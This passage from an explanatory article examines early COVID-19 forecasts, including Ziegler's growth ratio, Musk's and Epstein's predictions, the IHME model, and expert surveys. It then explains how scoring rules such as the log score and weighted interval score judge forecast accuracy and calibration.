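| Day 40 (29 February) | Peak | 909 new cases, the first wave's record | A few dozen cases in total |
| Day 70 (30 March) | Almost zero | About 100 new cases a day | About 14,000 new cases a day |

The peak date is exactly right for South Korea and far too early for the United States. Counting from the 100th case instead puts day 40 on 11 April in the United States, close to the first peak there, but on 31 March in South Korea, a month after its peak. Day 70 falls on 11 May in the United States, where total cases rose by an average of 28,000 a day between 6 April and 14 May.

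Case counts from later months were stronger evidence against the claim. The United States added a record 190,059 cases on 13 November, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2020), and its total passed 10.8 million. South Korea had new waves in August and December, and the December wave exceeded 1,000 cases a day.

Ben-Israel was partly right about policy, since South Korea's cases did fall without a national lockdown. But he listed it among countries that "ignored" the infection and carried on almost as normal, even though officials had isolated thousands of infected church members and many people had stopped travelling. The Korean decline is evidence that a country can control an outbreak without a lockdown, but not that an outbreak ends regardless of what people do.

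The mathematician Zvi Ziegler supplied some of Ben-Israel's calculations and made a more careful argument. Ziegler (2020), in *Pandemic Spread*, divided each day's cumulative total by the previous day's:

I(n) = A(n + 1) / A(n)

He averaged this ratio over each week. Like any growth rate, it is unaffected by a steady undercount. In data up to 13 May, the ratio fell steadily towards 1 in all 27 countries and nine American states he studied. On 5 April he predicted that it would drop below 1.05 in most of Western Europe by the end of the month, and it did. He called values below 1.05 a "comfort zone" in which governments could relax restrictions further. Belarus had imposed no restrictions but followed the same pattern, so he concluded that public awareness mattered more than severe rules.

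The prediction was correct, but a falling ratio doesn't show that an epidemic is ending. If a country has 1,000 new cases every day, its total after 20 days is 20,000 and the next day's ratio is 1.05. After 50 days the ratio is 1.02, although the epidemic has not shrunk. The ratio falls even when daily cases are rising, provided they rise more slowly than exponentially. If a country has 100 new cases on the first day, 200 on the second, 300 on the third and so on, the ratio falls to 1.05 after 40 days.

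The threshold means little later in an epidemic, as American data show. On 13 November the United States recorded 190,059 new cases, the most in a day until then. Because it already had about 10.6 million cases, the ratio was only 1.018, well inside the comfort zone by Ziegler's measure. The ratio had been about the same in mid-May, when daily cases were a small fraction of the November figure.

The ratio could also rise again. In South Korea it rose from about 1.002 in early August 2020 to 1.024 on 27 August, when the country reported 441 new cases. Ziegler asked for tests on future data and mentioned the possibility of a second wave. A ratio of daily cases from one week to the next would have given a better warning, because it rises above 1 as soon as cases start growing again.

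### Two forecasts from mid-March

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, made the best-known forecast of an early end. On 19 March he tweeted that current trends pointed to "probably close to zero new cases in US too by end of April" (Gizmodo, 2020). According to a later Gizmodo article, the country was recording about 20,000 new cases a day by the end of April, and the rise in the national total suggests the number was higher.

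The word "too" implies a comparison with another country, probably China. *Elon Musk working on ventilators but predicts close to zero new coronavirus*, a press report about the tweet, attributes the forecast to the sharp drop in China's infections. China had reported no new local infections that same day, according to Zhang and colleagues. None of the press accounts quoted here links the forecast to South Korea.

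Musk had also used American data. In *Elon Musk keeps downplaying the severity of coronavirus*, Holmes describes a CDC chart that Musk shared the night before the tweet. Musk thought it showed confirmed cases levelling off within weeks and becoming negligible by the end of April. The chart carried a warning that it might not yet include illnesses from the previous nine days.

That warning matters because a chart of cases by the date people fell ill nearly always drops at the right-hand edge. Suppose 1,000 people fall ill every day and half of them enter the count within six days. The chart then shows about 500 cases for the day six days ago and fewer for each day since, even though the same number of people fell ill each day. Anyone who mistakes this drop for a real decline will see a peak at almost any point in an epidemic.

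BuzzFeed News' *Elon Musk Incorrectly Tweeted Children Are "Essentially Immune" From The Coronavirus* gives Musk's belief that children were safe from the virus as another partial reason. Electrek's *Elon Musk says 'coronavirus panic is worse than virus itself'* reports that a few days earlier he had told Tesla staff that confirmed cases would not exceed 0.1% of the American population, a guess he based on CDC data. That is about 331,000 people, and the American count passed it by 6 April.

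On 16 March, when the United States had 67 deaths, the legal scholar Richard Epstein predicted in an essay for the Hoover Institution (2020) that American deaths would eventually total 500. He then changed the figure to 5,000, saying that the first number had been a mistake. He also expected fewer than 50,000 deaths and fewer than a million cases worldwide.

The United States already had 592 deaths on 24 March. The Washington Post (2020), in *U.S. coronavirus deaths surpass 10,000*, reported that the toll had passed that mark by 6 April, so within three weeks even the corrected figure was only about half the actual toll. By the end of April, the world had at least 233,000 deaths and 3.2 million cases, according to CNN's *April 30 coronavirus news* (2020).

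Epstein's essay uses South Korea mainly to show who was dying. The country had 75 deaths among 8,162 cases, and nearly 90% of those who died were 60 or older. He argued that such low death rates among younger people did not justify closing everything. He expected cases to fall soon for reasons that did not depend on South Korea. China was down to 16 new cases in its latest report, and he inferred from this that Italy's cases would not keep rising exponentially. He also expected people to take precautions and milder strains to replace deadlier ones.

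He was right that people change their behaviour and that a model with a fixed reproduction number ignores this. But he had no estimate of how quickly the change would work. He wrote that the 672 American cases of 15 March were not a sign that thousands a day would follow, and two weeks later there were about 14,000 a day. He also guessed that the share of Korean patients who died would decline, but it had more than doubled by June.

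### The first IHME model

The most influential forecast of this kind came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington. It released its first COVID-19 model on 26 March to tell hospitals when demand for beds and ventilators would peak. The researchers fitted a curve to deaths rather than cases because they considered death counts more accurate. They also objected that SEIR models assumed random mixing and left out changes in behaviour, according to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*.

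Findl and Suárez (2021), in *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, give the curve for cumulative deaths:

D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here p is the final number of deaths, β is the day daily deaths peak, and α sets how steeply they rise. The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and equals 0 in the middle. Cumulative deaths are therefore p/2 on day β, and daily deaths then fall at the same rate as they rose.

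The researchers could not determine p or β from American deaths in late March. They estimated how long after social distancing the peak would come by using data from Wuhan, the only complete epidemic they had, and later added 19 cities in Italy and Spain. The model then estimated where each American state was on the curve. It assumed that any state without strict measures would introduce them within seven days, and that every state would keep them until 30 May.

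KQED lists the model's changing forecasts. In late March the central estimate was 81,114 American deaths over four months, with a 95% interval from 38,242 to 162,106. It fell to about 60,000 in early April, then rose to 68,000 a week later. The forecast for New York rose from 10,243 to 15,546 in three days, and the one for Massachusetts rose from 5,625 to 8,219 in five days. The forecasts changed partly because early versions of the model used single days' deaths instead of a moving average, which also made the Utah forecast unstable.

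The United States passed 60,000 deaths before the end of April and had more than 125,000 by 1 July, according to *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*. New York had 31,125 deaths by 22 June, above the upper limit of 26,444 from the 27 March forecast.

The assumption of a symmetrical curve could by itself explain an error this large. A final total of 60,000 implies 30,000 deaths by the peak. If deaths had then taken three times as long to fall as to rise, another 90,000 people would have died after the peak, for a total of 120,000. The forecast of when deaths would peak was much more accurate. President Trump said at a White House briefing at the end of March that, according to modelling, deaths would peak in two weeks, and daily deaths did level off at around 2,000 in April.

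Epidemiologists objected that the model did not represent how the virus spread. Britta Jewell of Imperial College London and her colleagues criticised its assumption that distancing policies had the same effect everywhere. A team led by the statistician Sally Cripps found that the next day's deaths fell outside the model's 95% interval 70% of the time, instead of the expected 5% or so. Ruth Etzioni of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center worried that the falling forecasts might lead people to believe that weak measures had prevented a much larger death toll, and to relax those measures too soon.

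IHME's Theo Vos replied that the revisions were well within the published uncertainty and that evidence from abroad was making the researchers more confident about the curve's shape. IHME's director, Christopher Murray, argued that models like Imperial College's assumed people would go on living as before, whereas Wuhan had shown that distancing brings an earlier peak. On 17 April IHME replaced the single bell curve with a weighted sum of 13 bell curves whose peaks were two days apart. This allowed a flat top and a slower decline, and the forecasts improved. But the Center for Health Journalism's *Tracking COVID-19 models can feel like a brutal roller coaster* points out that the early approach still assumed a single crest followed by a steady fall towards zero.

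*How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (Schroeder, 2021) offers a different defence. The website's heading was "Covid-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020," so Schroeder interprets the numbers as estimates under that condition, which much of the country never met. The 107,000 deaths by the end of May therefore don't refute the projection of 60,000, and the difference of 47,000 might even be the number of deaths due to weaker measures. Germany, with about a quarter of the American population, had 9,000 deaths in its first wave, so 60,000 was not absurd for a strict lockdown.

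This explains why the White House was wrong to cite the model in support of a shorter period of distancing, but it is less convincing as a defence of the model's accuracy. A state's future policy can hardly affect how many people die tomorrow, so the condition does not explain why the next-day intervals failed. Spain did impose a strict lockdown, and its deaths still declined more slowly than the symmetrical curve predicted. Murray also defended the model as a forecast, and hospitals needed a forecast to prepare for the patients who would actually arrive.

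### South Korea's Omicron wave

The Korean curve that looked finished in spring 2020 was only the first of several waves. By the end of 2021 the country had reported about 635,000 cases, only 1.2% of its population. The more contagious Omicron variant then spread while the government was easing restrictions and after it had given up most contact tracing. On 17 March 2022 health officials announced 621,328 new cases, more than 60 times the country's total at the end of March 2020. At the peak, South Korea's weekly average of new cases per person was about three times the highest American average, which came in January 2022.

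The next table uses Johns Hopkins' counts, which ended in March 2023. The figures are rounded.

| | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cases by the end of 2021, as a share of population | 1% | 17% |
| Reported cases by March 2023, as a share of population | 59% | 31% |
| Reported deaths per million by the end of 2021 | 110 | 2,500 |
| Reported deaths per million by March 2023 | 660 | 3,400 |

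South Korea ended with almost twice as many reported cases per person as the United States but about a fifth as many deaths. (Reported cases include repeat infections, so South Korea's 59% is not exactly the share of people infected.) The main reason is that South Koreans mostly caught the virus later. About 98% of the country's cases came after the start of 2022, when roughly 85% of the population had received two vaccine doses and most older people had also had a booster. Omicron was also less likely to kill than the Delta variant before it. Nearly three-quarters of American deaths happened before 2022, many of them before vaccines were available.

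From 2022 onwards, about one in 1,000 reported Korean cases ended in death. In the United States the figure for 2020 and 2021 was about 15 in 1,000. South Korea could therefore overtake the United States in cases without coming near it in deaths.

Part of the reversal in cases came from differences in how the two countries counted them. South Korea began accepting rapid tests at clinics as confirmation in March 2022, while most Americans who tested positive at home never entered the official count. Using antibody surveys, the CDC estimated that about 58% of Americans had been infected by February 2022, when reported cases equalled about 24% of the population. A South Korean antibody survey that summer found evidence of past infection in about 57% of people, when the official count was 38%. South Korea may therefore only have caught up with the level of actual infection that the United States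 had reached months earlier.

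## Setting a range and scoring the forecast

A forecaster who copies the curves of several reference countries gets several numbers for the same day. A best case and a worst case, such as the two curves for Utah, do not show how likely each is. The forecaster can give each curve a probability and combine them into one distribution, which can then be scored once the real count is known.

### Mixing the paths

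On 15 March 2020, the United States had about 3,500 reported cases. A forecaster who wanted a range for 29 March could consider three plausible paths.

| Path | Basis | Growth over 14 days | Total on 29 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea-like | South Korea's total from 1 to 15 March | 2.3-fold | 8,100 |
| Italy-like | Italy's growth of 21% a day from 4 to 14 March | 14.8-fold | 52,000 |
| Unchecked | Cases double every 2.5 days | 48.5-fold | 170,000 |

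These figures come from matching countries on total cases. Matching on cases per million would make the first figure several times larger. Italy was only ten days past the matching point, so the last four days of its path are a guess.

No path will be exactly right, so each needs a spread of its own. Suppose the logarithm of the total has a standard deviation of 0.4 on every path. The Italy-like total then has an 80% chance of falling between about 31,000 and 87,000. The combined forecast is

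P(total ≤ x) = w₁ × P₁(total ≤ x) + w₂ × P₂(total ≤ x) + w₃ × P₃(total ≤ x)

where the weights w are the probabilities of the three paths and add up to 1. The forecasting website Metaculus has a tool for this. As McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022), in *Chimeric forecasting*, describe, its users can combine up to five bell-shaped curves and set the weight of each with a slider.

The weights are a matter of judgement. On 16 March, MIT Technology Review's *How bad can coronavirus get in the US?* (2020) called the United States' similarity to Italy the key question. A Washington Post report summarised in KFF Health News' *Experts Project As Many As 214 Million Americans Could Become Infected* said European modellers thought the United States would probably have an Italian-style surge, though the lack of testing made it hard to anticipate. Both support giving Italy a large weight, but neither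 gives a figure for that weight. The next table tries three sets of weights. Its last column uses 122,653, one of the two published counts for 29 March.

| Weights (Korea-like / Italy-like / unchecked) | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of more than 122,653 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 5,500 | 12,000 | 105,000 | 8% |
| 20% / 60% / 20% | 8,100 | 52,000 | 171,000 | 17% |
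| 10% / 40% / 50% | 18,500 | 92,000 | 238,000 | 40% |

The upper tail comes almost entirely from the unchecked path. In every row, the chance of more than 122,653 cases is roughly four-fifths of that path's weight. In the first row, moving five percentage points of weight from the unchecked path to the Korea-like one lowers the median only from 12,000 to 11,000, but the 90th percentile from 105,000 to 76,000. A forecaster who is careless about the least likely path, even after thinking hard about the most likely one, will therefore misjudge the top of the range, which is the part hospitals need most.

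Averaging the paths into one number would hide this. With the first set of weights, averaging the logarithms gives about 19,000 cases, which lies in a gap between the Korea-like and Italy-like paths. The mixture assigns only a 9% probability to the range from 13,500 to 31,000.

### Eighteen disease modellers

A day or two later, on 16 and 17 March, 18 experts who had spent much of their careers building or interpreting models of infectious disease answered a survey by McAndrew and Reich. It was the fifth of 13 weekly surveys between 18 February and 12 May, according to the project page, *COVID19 expert survey* (McAndrew and Reich, 2020). Power Line, citing FiveThirtyEight, reported the experts' combined forecast for 29 March as about 20,000 cases, with an 80% chance of between 10,500 and 81,500.

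The case count on 29 March was 122,653 or 139,061, depending on the source. The central forecast was too low by a factor of six or seven, and the count was at least 50% above the top of the range. Only three of the 18 experts had given an 80% interval that contained it.

Some readers suspected that FiveThirtyEight had printed the wrong date. One commenter under *Peter's COVID Consolidated Brief for 2 April* argued that the experts had been forecasting 23 March, when the count was 42,152. The commenter withdrew the claim after another reported that FiveThirtyEight staff had confirmed the data. A forecast of 20,000 would have been less than half the actual count even for 23 March.

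The experts' one-week forecast helps explain the miss. *Expert opinions*, a forum copy of the survey summary, reports that they expected reported cases to triple within a week. Tripling the 3,512 cases on 15 March gives about 10,500 on 22 March. Their forecast of 20,000 a week later implies that cases would less than double in the second week. The experts therefore underestimated current growth and also expected it to slow soon. Over the two weeks, they forecast growth of 13% a day, while the actual count grew by 29% a day.

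The experts may have misjudged testing rather than the virus. Hot Air (2020) pointed out that the United States was running 10,000 to 15,000 tests a day on 17 March and 100,000 a day by 29 March. The number of reported cases depends partly on how many tests laboratories can run, and an expert on epidemics has no special knowledge of that. But anyone forecasting reported cases has to allow for it, at least by widening the range.

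The same experts did better on a much longer forecast. They expected about 195,000 American deaths by the end of 2020, with an 80% interval of 19,000 to 1.2 million, and the reported total of 336,802 fell within it. The top of that interval was 63 times the bottom, compared with about eight times for cases on 29 March. They apparently recognised how uncertain the year-end total was but underestimated the uncertainty over the next two weeks.

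### Plain extrapolation

Before crediting a forecast with skill, it helps to compare it with what someone with no knowledge of epidemics would have predicted. Starting from 3,500 cases, doubling every three days gives about 89,000 after 14 days, and doubling every two and a half days gives about 170,000. The actual count was between the two, so extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart would have predicted it far better than the experts did.

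But the half-day difference in doubling time nearly doubles the forecast. Nobody in mid-March could measure the doubling time that precisely, because late reports and new laboratories distorted the counts. An honest extrapolation would have needed a wide range too.

Extrapolation also works only until growth changes. *Challenging predictions with data* (Tyre, 2020) compared a time-series model with the experts' later forecast for 5 April, which was 386,500 cases with an 80% interval of 280,500 to 581,500. The model used data up to 29 March and assumed a constant growth rate. It overshot, and the experts were much closer. The count was about 312,000 on the morning of 5 April and 337,000 a day later, both inside the experts' interval. The experts had anticipated a slowdown that extrapolation missed, although two weeks earlier they had missed a rise that simple extrapolation could have predicted.

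When Tyre refitted the model, he found another fault. It allowed the cumulative total to fall. He suggested forecasting daily cases and adding them up. The mixture for 29 March has a mild version of the same fault. Its Korea-like path gives about a 2% chance that the total will be below the 3,500 cases already reported.

Some forecasters said openly that they were extrapolating. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2020), in *COVID-19 short-term forecasts Confirmed 2020-03-28*, used no epidemic model and warned that successful control measures would invalidate their figures. Such methods are hard to beat over short periods. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts*, compared CDC-collected forecasts of American deaths with a simple time-series benchmark. No team beat the benchmark one week ahead, though some did three and four weeks ahead.

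### Scoring a single forecast

Percentage errors treat high and low forecasts unequally. A forecast that is too low can never be more than 100% wrong, while one that is too high can be 500% wrong or more. With multiplicative growth it is fairer to use the logarithm of the ratio:

log error = ln(forecast / outcome)

On a log scale, a forecast of half the outcome and one of twice the outcome have errors of the same size. The experts' log error was ln(20,000 / 122,653), or −1.81. Dividing by ln 2 shows that their forecast was 2.6 doublings too low, which is about a week of growth at the pace of late March. The United States had passed 20,000 cases about eight days before the date being forecast.

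This measures only the central figure. To score the whole distribution, McAndrew and Reich used the log score:

log score = ln(probability the forecast gave to what happened)

The best possible log score is 0, which a forecaster earns by giving the correct range a probability of 100%. Both published figures fall between 100,000 and 150,000. The three mixtures gave that range probabilities of 4%, 9% and 16%, for log scores of −3.2, −2.5 and −1.8. A forecaster who considered only the Korea-like path would have given it a probability of about two in ten billion, for a score of −22.5.

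The gap between −22.5 and −3.2 shows why a forecaster should keep some weight on other paths. Moving 10% of the weight from the Korea-like path to others prevents a very low score if that path is wrong, and lowers the score by only about 0.1 if it is right, because ln(0.9) is −0.11.

The log score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they really believe. Checking only whether an interval contained the outcome is not proper, since anyone can pass by forecasting between zero and 331 million cases. The interval score corrects this by adding a charge for width:

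interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval)

Here l and u are the ends of the interval and α is the probability left outside it, 0.2 for an 80% interval. The distance is zero if the interval contains the outcome. Lower scores are better. The experts' interval was 71,000 cases wide and missed the outcome of 122,653 by 41,153. Its score is ten times the miss plus the width, or 482,530.

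The weighted interval score (WIS) combines several intervals with the error of the median, m. With a single interval and an outcome y, it is

WIS = (½ × |y − m| + (α/2) × interval score) / 1.5

The WIS of a single-number forecast equals its absolute error in cases, so single numbers and ranges can go in the same table. The scores below use the count of 122,653 cases.

| Forecast for 29 March | Central figure | 80% interval | Outcome divided by central figure | WIS |
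|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | 20,000 | 10,500 to 81,500 | 6.1 | 66,000 |
| Mixture, 60/30/10 | 12,000 | 5,500 to 105,000 | 10.2 | 55,000 |
| Mixture, 20/60/20 | 52,000 | 8,100 to 171,000 | 2.4 | 34,000 |
| Mixture, 10/40/50 | 92,000 | 18,500 to 238,000 | 1.3 | 25,000 |
| Doubling every 3 days | 89,000 | none | 1.4 | 34,000 |
| Doubling every 2.5 days | 170,000 | none | 0.7 | 47,000 |

The first mixture has a worse central figure than the experts but a better score, because its range extends higher. The two extrapolations are almost equally wrong on the logarithmic scale, but the lower one gets a better WIS because WIS measures errors in number of cases. A forecaster can avoid this by applying WIS to the logarithms of the case counts. With the other published count, 139,061, the extrapolation with the faster doubling time would be the better of the two.

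The mixtures' scores don't show that mixing beats experts, because good paths and weights are easy to choose once the outcome is known. Someone who trusted the Korean comparison in March might have left out the unchecked path.

### What a shared miss shows about calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if their 80% intervals contain the outcome about 80% of the time. Only three of the 18 experts' intervals contained the count for 29 March. Katy Milkman, a Wharton professor quoted by Hot Air, called this astounding and treated it as overconfidence. But good calibration does not necessarily mean that about 14 of the 18 intervals should have contained the count, because all of them were forecasts of the same number.

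That reasoning would work if the forecasts were unrelated, but all 18 experts forecast the same number on the same two days from much the same data. If they were all perfectly calibrated and gave identical intervals, all 18 would miss one time in five and all 18 would succeed the rest of the time, so a count of 14 would never occur.

Real experts differ, so their forecasts carry somewhat more information than a single forecast. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent forecasts:

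effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their successes. With 18 experts and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 1.9. The survey of mid-March is closer to two tests of calibration than to 18.

The size of a miss still matters, and the log score reflects it even on one question. An expert who treated anything above 30,000 cases as practically impossible made a worse error than one whose interval ended at 100,000. Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020) reports that on 20 February a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave only a 3% chance of more than 200,000 coronavirus cases a month later. The total did pass 200,000. Events with a 3% chance do happen, but someone who had said 30% would deserve ten times as much credit for that question,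 a difference of 2.3 in log score.

Measuring calibration requires many questions spread over time, and the 13 surveys are a start. McAndrew and Reich pooled the experts' answers with equal weights, using the same formula as the mixture of paths but with experts in place of countries. In the first four surveys, the pooled median for cases at the end of the week was 51% too low on average. From the fifth survey onwards, the average error was 2.5%. The pooled 90% intervals still contained the outcome in all 13 surveys.

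This record is consistent with the failure for 29 March because the 13 successes were forecasts for the end of the same week, while the failure was a forecast for almost two weeks ahead. Errors in the growth rate compound, so a forecast that assumes 13% daily growth when the actual rate is 29% is too low by a factor of 2.5 after one week and 6.1 after two. A 90% interval is also wider than an 80% one, so it is more likely to contain the outcome.

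Pooling widens the range further, because experts disagree:

variance of the pool = average variance of the experts' forecasts + variance of their central estimates

Eighteen narrow intervals centered on different values can therefore combine into one wide interval. So individual experts can be overconfident even when their pooled forecast is not, although the pooled 80% interval for 29 March also missed the outcome.

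The pooled 90% intervals contained all 13 outcomes, which might mean that they were too wide, as McAndrew and Reich suggest. This is weak evidence, because perfectly calibrated 90% intervals would contain all 13 outcomes about a quarter of the time if the outcomes were independent.

The average error of 2.5% can also mislead, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the pooled median in the fifth survey, on 16 and 17 March, was close to the expected tripling, that forecast was about 69% too low, and the other eight must have averaged roughly 11% too high. The experts were no longer consistently too low, which is an improvement, but a smaller one than the average implies. McAndrew and Reich note that accuracy improved after 9 March, when they began sending the experts weekly feedback. By then the experts also had more data, and growth soon became steadier.

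The pooled forecast beat at least half of the individual experts on 36 of the 44 questions with a measurable outcome. Giving more weight to experts with better records did not significantly improve it, because the same people were not consistently better. In the first five surveys, the typical expert's forecast of weekly cases scored below that of an "unskilled forecaster", which spreads probability evenly between the lowest and highest values that any expert gave. This benchmark is harder to beat than its name suggests, because its range comes from the whole group's forecasts.

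### Experts, laypeople and Metaculus

Experts' forecasting errors do not show that other people would have done better. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public for *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). The experts were epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers, clinicians and a virologist. Everyone forecast four quantities for the end of the year and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

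| | Experts | Laypeople | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Median forecast of UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Share whose range contained the number of deaths | 36% | 10% | |
| Share whose range contained the number of infections | 40% | 8% | |

Experts and laypeople both forecast too low and were overconfident, but the experts were less so. The typical layperson's forecast of infections was off by a factor of 26, and the typical expert's by a factor of 3. The experts were also more accurate than the quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test, although for deaths, one of the two measures of accuracy showed no significant difference between those groups.

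The study has the same weakness as the American survey, because everyone in it forecast the same four outcomes. Those outcomes were also not independent, because Recchia and colleagues calculated infections by dividing deaths by an estimated fatality rate, which was itself the answer to another question. They also recruited the experts through social media. The comparison between experts and laypeople is more reliable than the percentages, since the same bad luck affected both groups.

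The trained amateurs on Metaculus did no better than the modellers in March. Commenters under *Peter's COVID Consolidated Brief for 2 April* pointed to a similar Metaculus question about cases in the Americas on 27 March, whose median forecast was also too low by a factor of about six.

Metaculus joined the expert surveys in late April, and Metaculus later published a comparison in its own favour. Some questions asked for the probability of each of several ranges, and Metaculus scored these with the Brier score:

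Brier score = Σ (probability given to each range − 1 if it happened, 0 if not)²

For the American total on 10 May, Metaculus users gave the correct range a 63% probability and the experts gave it 24%, for scores of 0.22 and 0.71, where lower is better. Over four such questions, the average scores were 0.30 for Metaculus and 0.66 for the experts. On four other questions that asked for a single number, the median forecasts were off by an average of 11% for Metaculus and 26% for the experts.

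Eight questions are very few, and the experts' average error depends heavily on one of them. The experts were closer than Metaculus on deaths in the whole country and in Illinois. Their worst result was for daily cases in Georgia, where Metaculus compared a forecast of 1,044 with an actual figure of 659. But the experts had made two forecasts for Georgia, 1,044 if the state loosened its restrictions and 487 if it did not. McAndrew and Reich judged the second condition closer to what Georgia did. Using 487 reduces the experts' average error from 26% to about 18%, still higher than Metaculus's.

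Metaculus also left a ninth question out of its main averages. It asked for the number of cases on a tracking spreadsheet at 4 p.m. on 26 April, and users disagreed about whether the spreadsheet would show that day's count or the previous day's. Metaculus scored 1.10 on that question and the experts 0.73, so the timing of a count could change which group looked better.

Crowds and models may be good at different things. McAndrew and colleagues describe a project in Germany and Poland in which a crowd of forecasters predicted cases better than computer models did, but predicted deaths less well. Deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, so a model can use case counts to predict deaths, but it has no similar early signal for cases.

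### When case forecasts failed

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of American case forecasts in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. They scored 9.7 million forecasts that 24 teams submitted to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub from July 2020, after the first wave, to December 2021. The forecasts covered counties, states and the whole country, one to four weeks ahead. The baseline forecast assumed that weekly cases would stay at their latest level, with a range around it.

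Half of the 22 national models had a better WIS than this baseline, but only seven models did at state level. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes most forecasts as better than the baseline. The Hub's combined forecast, which took the median of the teams' models, was among the most reliable. A version that weighted models by past performance did no better.

Most teams' ranges were too narrow. One team's 95% intervals contained the outcome only 23% of the time, and only one model's contained it at least 90% of the time at every geographical level. No model's 50% intervals contained the outcome more than 36% of the time. These results cover millions of forecasts over 73 weeks and several waves, so they are much stronger evidence of overconfidence than the survey of March 2020, even though forecasts made in the same week tend to be wrong together.

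The forecasts failed mainly when cases were changing quickly. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. Teams generally forecast too few cases while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. Confident forecasts of an increase were most common when cases were about to peak. The flat baseline never predicts a rise or a fall, but it beat most teams during both because it had a wider range.

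To check whether bad data were to blame, Lopez and colleagues left out weeks with later corrections or extreme counts, but the results barely changed. A more likely cause is that only three of the 26 models they evaluated assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period. Forecasts were also worse for small counties, where chance events matter more, than for large ones.

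In November 2020, as the winter wave began, even the combined forecast's one-week 95% intervals from the Hub contained the actual count in fewer than half of the states and territories. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021, after further failures in later waves. In its last set, published just as Omicron was spreading, the actual count fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon from one to four weeks ahead.
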